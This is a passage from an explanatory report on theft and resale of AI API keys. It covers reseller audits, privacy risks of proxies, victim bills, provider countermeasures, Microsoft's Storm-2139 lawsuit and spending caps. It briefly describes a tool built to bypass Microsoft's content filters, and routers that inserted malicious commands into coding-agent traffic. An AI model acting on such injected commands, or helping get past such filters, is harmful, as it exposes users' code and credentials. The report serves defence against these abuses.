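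Not all of the 11 mismatches are evidence of fraud. In six, the apparent substitute was weaker than the model ordered, but in four others it was newer or larger, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Some of these may be errors by the program or careless routing. When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions.

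A service can also perform badly when it appears to run the right model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three unofficial ones. The fingerprints still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sellers may have changed its settings or instructions, but the test can't show what they did.

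Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models and compared sellers by price. They asked 20 third-party services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. Half the services charged less than the official price, and half charged the same or more. Seven of the ten cheaper services differed noticeably from the official model, compared with two of the other ten. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

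The results also changed over time, so a customer can't rely on a single check of a service for long. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model, seven switched between passing and failing.

Five services also counted between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official provider did for identical requests, and account balances confirmed that at least one charged for the excess. With 4,200 extra tokens, a 1,000-token question would be billed as 5,200, so even at a 70 per cent discount the customer would pay 56 per cent more for the input than the official price.

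Neither audit covered a service known to run on stolen keys. Wu and colleagues considered only sellers that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, which excludes many of the sellers that Unit 42 and Okta describe. Those sellers may well be worse, but the audits don't include the evidence to show it.

The buyer also gives up privacy. Encryption protects a request on its way to the reseller and again on its way to the provider, but the proxy in between has to decrypt it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the proxy handles the complete request and answer as readable text. An operator can keep copies without changing the answers, so testing them would not reveal the copying.

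The danger is greater for customers who use coding assistants, because these programs send source code, which may contain passwords and keys, and can act on the instructions that come back. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a study of 428 such intermediaries, in which 18 (about 4 per cent) misused credentials passing through them and 9 inserted malicious commands. Customers looking for cheap tokens can therefore have their own keys stolen and misused. Wu and colleagues confirmed no inserted malicious commands in 3,332 answers, but they sent only simple, harmless requests, which might not have triggered any.

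## What do victims lose, who pays, and what have providers done?

The owner of a stolen key usually has to pay for its use. In February 2026, someone obtained the Google Cloud API key of a three-developer company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, and ran up $82,314.44 in charges on 11 and 12 February. One of the developers reported the figure on Reddit and feared that the charges would bankrupt the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Most of the money went on Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models, according to The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026), an AI-written article based on press reports.

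### Charges of up to $1 million

Companies that investigate break-ins report larger figures. The Hacker News reports that Google and Mandiant saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the attackers' access. UNC6993, the group behind the fake AI portal, quickly ran up more than $100,000, according to Duggan. Unit 42 has also handled cases where charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and stopped the theft. These are charges on real accounts, unlike Sysdig's calculations of what an attacker could spend in a day. But neither Google nor Unit 42 names the victims, so both may be describing some of the same cases.

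Press reports differ on how fast the largest bill grew. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, writes that an attacker supplying the reseller Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Sugue gives both figures but doesn't connect them. If the whole sum had built up in those eight hours, each call would have cost about $2, compared with about two cents per successful request in the Polish taxi-dispatch case.

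The bill more likely accumulated over a longer period that included the eight-hour burst than during the burst alone. Google would probably have mentioned a day with nearly $1 million in charges instead of giving "exceeding $100,000" as its one-day figure. The burst alone could still account for the bill, because a call can cost $2 if it sends a very long text to an expensive model.

MSSP Alert reports that Sysdig saw 80,000 calls in three hours in July 2024, which cost the victim $24,000 to $30,000. Sysdig itself reported 61,000 calls in a three-hour burst that month. The cost looks more like an estimate than an invoice because it is given as a range.

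The cases with both an amount and a duration allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Charges | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish taxi-dispatch company | $13,946 | 90 minutes | $9,300 |
| Service account meant for Google Sheets | $17,000 | 3 hours | $5,700 |
| Google's one-day figure | over $100,000 | 1 day | over $4,100 |
| Mexican startup | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,700 |
| Non-profit that evaluates AI | about $600,000 | 3 weeks | $1,200 |

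Duggan mentions the non-profit, where a thief used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in model charges. They grew the most slowly of the five, yet came to more than seven times the startup's because the theft lasted three weeks. The fastest burst in the table produced the smallest bill, so at least in these cases, how long the theft lasted mattered more than how fast the charges grew.

Victims can lose service as well as money. In one of Google's cases, an attacker registered an internet domain that resembled one of the victim's internal hosts and used it to feed the victim's model access to a reseller called newapi.pro. Markovic reports that this drained the victim's quotas. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, concerns a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil. In it, the operator of a startup that makes exam software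 for students says its apps have stopped working while it seeks a full refund. Sysdig also counts the staff and technology needed to fight the attacks as a cost.

Most of the largest figures come from firms that sell security services, and those firms choose which cases to publish. Some of their stories can't be checked. *LLMjacking — How AI API Key Theft Works*, a blog post by the security consultancy Kuboid Secure Layer, opens with a startup whose monthly OpenAI bill rose from $400 to $67,000, but names neither the company nor a source. Victims who post on forums also have an interest, since they usually want a refund, though their provider can check their claims against its own records. None of this material supports an estimate of the average loss.

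### Who pays?

The account owner is liable at first. Unit 42 says victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money, and that the cost can bankrupt smaller businesses.

The Mexican startup's experience initially fits that description. Its developers deleted the key, switched off Gemini and asked Google for help. A Google representative reportedly cited the "shared responsibility model", under which Google secures its platform and customers secure what they build on it, including their keys. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the company tried to negotiate but Google offered no adjustment. This had not changed by 5 March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). There seems to be no public account of how the dispute ended, so it is unclear whether the company paid the $82,314 it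 was charged.

Other Google customers have recovered some of their money. One disputed $9,337.48 in Gemini charges. Google first denied the claim but later credited $7,039.56, about three-quarters. Another customer, however, reported that a dispute was still unresolved after two months and that Google had terminated the account in the meantime. The developer who posted *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key* did so partly because Google staff had helped other victims on the forum.

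Unit 42's phrase "very little recourse" therefore doesn't fit every case, though it may well be right about what customers can demand. A credit seems to depend on the provider's goodwill. Kuboid advises victims to report the theft promptly and ask for a credit, but warns that there is no guarantee. The forum cases also involve small sums, and a provider may be more willing to forgive $7,000 than $1 million.

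There is a reasonable case for making the customer pay. Only the customer can keep a key out of published code, and a promise to refund every theft would give customers less reason to be careful. It would also invite false claims from people who had used the tokens themselves.

The argument is weaker when the customer couldn't have known about the danger or the provider had already seen it. Google had told website owners their map keys weren't secret, and those keys later began to work for Gemini. The customer who recovered three-quarters of the charges says Google's trust and safety staff had flagged the project before the charges occurred. If so, Google was better placed than the customer to stop the spending, and a refund would give it a reason to act sooner next time.

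### Blocking the key

Providers can intervene at several points between the theft of a key and the bill. The earliest is when a key becomes public. AWS searches for exposed keys and restricts what they can do. The restriction did not cover Bedrock during Permiso's 2024 experiment, but AWS has since added Bedrock to it. The restriction helps only with keys that AWS finds. A key that an infostealer copies from a laptop, or that an intruder reads on a company's server, may never appear anywhere AWS looks.

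Google was slower to act on the website keys. Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, after finding 2,863 working keys in a large public archive of web pages. According to The Daily Perspective, Google first said the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug after Truffle Security showed that some exposed keys were on Google's own product websites. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That period ended on 19 February 2026, and Google had not fixed the underlying cause.

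By early March, Google had said it was blocking leaked keys from accessing Gemini. It also promised to notify owners of leaks and to limit new keys from AI Studio, its website for developers, to Gemini by default. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini API has rejected requests made with unrestricted keys, meaning keys whose owners haven't limited their use. This should stop an old maps key from accidentally giving access to Gemini, but a thief can still use a stolen key that its owner created for Gemini. The Polish company's $13,946 burst of charges came three weeks after the change.

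The published accounts don't establish whether the flaw led to the theft from the Mexican startup. They say only that someone compromised the key, which may have been an old maps key but could equally have been an ordinary Gemini key that leaked. The Daily Perspective presents the flaw as the cause, and the theft did take place while Truffle Security was still waiting for a fix.

Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire quickly. At the startup's average rate of spending during the theft, a stolen credential that lasts an hour would cost at most about $1,700, compared with $82,314 over two days. A thief can still easily use a leaked key before it expires.

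Short-lived credentials also offer little protection if an attacker can issue new ones. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker had a long-term key, but the cloud service initially denied it access to the models. The attacker then used the account to obtain temporary credentials, gained wider permissions and tried again. A company that adopts short-lived credentials therefore also has to remove its old long-term keys.

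Requiring approval before a customer can use a model can stop an attacker whose key has few permissions, but anyone who can act as an administrator can usually give the approval. AWS's approval form may have slowed some intruders down in 2024, but the attacker in CrowdStrike's case opened the cloud service's administrative website and completed the requirements there. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in the first two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, almost nine times the rate in the Polish case.

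### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Microsoft took legal action against the people selling the access. In December 2024, it filed a civil complaint in a federal court in Virginia against ten unnamed people, whom it accused of using Azure OpenAI keys stolen from customers in the United States. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. Kuboid's account of the case describes three groups: people who built the tools, people who adapted and sold them, and people who used them to generate material the providers prohibit.

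One tool, de3u, let users create images with OpenAI's DALL-E model through stolen Azure keys and had features for bypassing Microsoft's content filters. A reverse proxy at aitism.net forwarded the requests and hid their origin.

The lawsuit became public in January 2025, when Microsoft obtained a court order to seize aitism.net. Members of the network began trying to identify one another online, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with criminal investigations. Kuboid's account ends before any judgment.

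Seizing a proxy can cut off all of a reseller's customers at once, while cancelling a key removes only one of the reseller's credentials. Jet Night has announced several outages that Markovic says probably followed victims cancelling their keys, but it kept selling. A reseller whose proxy is seized can move to a new domain. Microsoft's lawsuit disrupted one network but didn't stop the trade. The sellers that Google, Okta and Pillar Security described were all operating a year or more later.

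### Alerts and spending caps

If the other measures fail, the owner's loss depends on whether anything stops the spending. Most cloud customers can set a budget alert, which sends a message when spending passes a chosen amount. The Daily Perspective stated in March 2026 that Google, AWS and Microsoft's Azure had no hard spending cap. Kuboid says most AI providers offer spending limits, but that customers often have to turn them on. By November Google was advising companies to set spending caps and separate quotas for each model, according to Sugue. A customer therefore has to check whether a setting labelled "limit" or "budget" stops the requests or only sends an email. Prepaid credit works like a cap unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups.

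An alert could have saved the startup most of its $82,314 bill. Its charges grew by about $1,700 an hour on average, so an alert set at $360, twice its normal monthly bill, would have gone out within about 13 minutes if the billing data were current. An owner who slept through the alert and read it eight hours later would have found about $14,000 in charges, 83 per cent less than the actual bill. The same alert would not have reduced the Polish company's losses during its overnight burst.

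An alert at half the expected monthly spending, as Kuboid suggests, would go off every month on an account with normal use, and its owner would soon learn to ignore it. Unit 42's advice to look for a sharp departure from normal use should produce fewer false alarms. The alert also has to reach someone who can cancel a key. Morin (2026) argues in *LLMjacking: From Emerging Threat to Black Market Reality* that security and finance staff should both review unexpected spikes in AI spending.

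A hard cap works even if nobody reads a message. The startup's thief would have reached a $500 cap in about 18 minutes. The final bill could still exceed $500, because a provider needs time to add up usage. A ten-minute delay would have added about $290 at the startup's rate and $1,550 at the Polish company's. Either total would still have been a small fraction of the actual charge.

However, a thief who reaches a spending cap also shuts down the owner's programs. Something similar happened to one developer with a $10 cap when Google suspended a Gemini project after its usage jumped overnight by more than 115,000 per cent. The charges were tiny, but the developer couldn't see the usage data until Google had considered an appeal. Anyone who wants to harm a company rather than use its models could trigger such a shutdown deliberately, and a low cap makes this quick and easy.

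Whether to accept this risk depends on what an outage costs. For a company that spends $180 a month on a model, a day without it is almost certainly better than an $82,314 bill. A company that earns $50,000 a day from a service built on a model might rationally prefer to risk a large bill. If a stolen key caused the outage, the owner can end it before the next month by cancelling the key and then raising the cap. If the attack comes through a public chatbot, raising the cap only gives the attacker more money to spend.

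Separate spending caps for each key or project often reduce the damage from a stolen key. Suppose a company has ten projects, each with its own key and a cap of $1,000 a month. If one key leaks, the thief can spend about $1,000 and stop one project, but the other nine keep running. If all ten shared one cap of $10,000 a month, the thief could spend ten times as much and stop them all. Separate caps work particularly well for test projects and internal tools, which often need little money and can tolerate an interruption.

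Separate caps for each project help less if one project brings in most of the company's income. That project needs a high cap to handle busy days, so a thief with its key can still run up a large bill, and reaching the cap still stops the company's most important service. The company could give the project's essential functions their own key and cap, but it would have to keep that key out of the less secure parts of its systems. If all the projects share one quota, a thief with one key might also slow down the other projects long before reaching any cap.

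An attacker with administrator access can avoid the caps. Unit 42 has seen stolen developer accounts for sale that would let an intruder remove billing limits and turn off alerts. Duggan describes attackers who connected their own cloud projects to victims' billing accounts. Caps on the victims' existing projects wouldn't have applied to the new ones. The whole billing account therefore needs a cap as well as the individual projects, and people who can run models or create projects shouldn't be able to change the account-wide cap.
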